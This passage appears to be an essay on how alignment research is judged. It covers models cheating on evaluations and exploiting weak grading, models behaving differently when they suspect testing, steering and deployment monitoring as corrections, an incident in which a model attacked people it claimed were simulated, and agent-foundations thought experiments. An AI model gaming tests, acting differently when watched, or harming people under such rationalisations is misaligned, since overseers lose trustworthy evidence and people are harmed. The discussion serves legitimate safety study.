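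On a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice's impression is that it takes advantage of weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does. These findings are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, much of the apparent improvement comes from recognising obvious traps. A training method that taught models to recognise traps would then score better on tests like these than one that made them slightly more honest everywhere.

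Researchers have tried several corrections, including subtracting the suspicion from the model's internal activity, as auditors did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic used similar steering on Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do the same. But steering may leave some of the suspicion in place, or cause bad behaviour by damaging the model. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help to check for damage, but there is no comparably simple check for remaining suspicion.

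Another way to correct for misleading tests is to observe how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and Hsu and Arnesen's team has started to track the gap between tests and use. Observing real use provides the kind of evidence that Lotfi and colleagues say alignment scores lack. It works for situations that come up often, but opportunities to seize power are rare, and waiting for one would be a bad way to check a benchmark.

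Developers can also try to make models behave the same whether or not they suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its written principles. If this worked, a model's suspicion wouldn't distort test results, but confirming that it worked would require a test the model doesn't recognise or a reliable way to remove its suspicion.

In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In later experiments, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

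### A program that makes diamonds

Some research directions have no scores that could mislead. Agent foundations, for example, is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would form beliefs, hold goals and make decisions. Its results are theorems, definitions and thought experiments. Outsiders find it hard to tell how far this work has progressed or how much of it is needed. The second question is like asking whether Newton's theory of gravity is enough to plan a Moon landing or whether the landing must wait for general relativity.

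One possible target comes from a 2015 thought experiment about an extremely powerful computer with access to the internet, an automated factory and plenty of money. Anyone who could program it to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, would have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Diamond is a good choice because it can be defined simply as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. Nobody has to settle what people value, so the objection of Lotfi and colleagues doesn't apply.

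An AI agent that makes diamonds when a user asks for them would not meet the target. Soares thinks training could produce a system that is quite good at making diamond-like things in many situations, but that it would pursue something else after its abilities jumped. He compares this to humans, whom evolution selected for having offspring and who then invented birth control. He thinks a system that predictably kept making diamonds after such a jump would be an "enormous advance". He considers truthfulness a harder goal because it involves questions such as what counts as manipulation. Getting a system to put two identical strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else is also harder, because the system must accept correction from people.

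Nobody should run the finished diamond program, because it would try to turn everything into diamond, including its makers. Progress therefore has to be shown on smaller pieces of the problem, such as defining diamond in a way that survives a change in the program's understanding of physics. A program that models the world as atoms may later discover that atoms consist of smaller particles, and must then identify what counts as "carbon" in the new theory. Researchers could build a simple artificial world, let an agent learn a rough version of its physics and then a finer one, and check whether it still makes the same thing. They would know the right answer because they wrote the world's rules. But the agent would be far weaker than the one in the thought experiment, so this test would also have the small-model problem.

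Progress could also come from a theorem, such as one stating when an agent that rewrites its own program keeps its goal. Proof-checking software can verify that such a theorem is correct, but not that real AI systems meet its assumptions. A proof that no program of a certain kind can keep its goal would also be progress, since people would know to avoid those designs.

Some theoretical ideas apply to existing systems. According to Soares, John Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format that depends more on the world than on the mind using them. If so, people might be able to find the concept of diamond inside a very alien system. Soares has doubts about the idea but praises it for attacking the central problem. It also seems partly testable now, because if it is right, networks of different designs should arrive at similar concepts when they learn about the same things.

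### Judging a direction without a test

Good and bad research directions are equally likely to lack a test, so by Bayes' rule the lack of one doesn't change the probability that a direction is good. Neither supporters nor critics can use the missing test, or the missing results, as evidence for their side.

Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish good neglected ideas from those that deserve neglect. They want to protect ideas like the LSTM, which attracted little attention for years after 1997. But all their examples eventually succeeded, and a fair count would also include the ideas from 1997 that people have ignored ever since for good reasons. They suggest judging neglected work by its rigour, clarity and originality, supporting it for a limited time, and checking later what came of it.

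Rigour alone is a poor guide, since the theorems about SVMs were correct too. Bengio and LeCun's arguments against local kernels were more useful because they led to the testable prediction that such kernels would do badly on varied images, such as photographs of toys.

Soares describes similar evidence that would support a theory of how AI systems think. Its supporters could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, or predict a model's strange failures before anyone had seen them. Both are possible with today's models, and neither requires a dangerous one. He would want several teams to have shown such abilities and to have competing theories of what happens as models grow.

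He also judges proposals by asking whether they would solve the central problem if everything went as their supporters hoped. To pass, interpretability would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump in abilities, the system's design would have to happen to be easy to direct, and people would have to understand the system well enough to direct it. This test reveals gaps that a benchmark score would hide, but the result depends on whether one expects the jump. Someone who expects gradual change could reasonably prefer the proposals he dismisses.

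A funder who is unsure about the jump could support some work under each assumption and ask each group to name in advance a result that would count against its approach. For theorists, this might be a failed prediction about an existing model, or an artificial world in which their agent loses its goal. A group that can't name one may still be right, but the funder has little reason to renew its grant.
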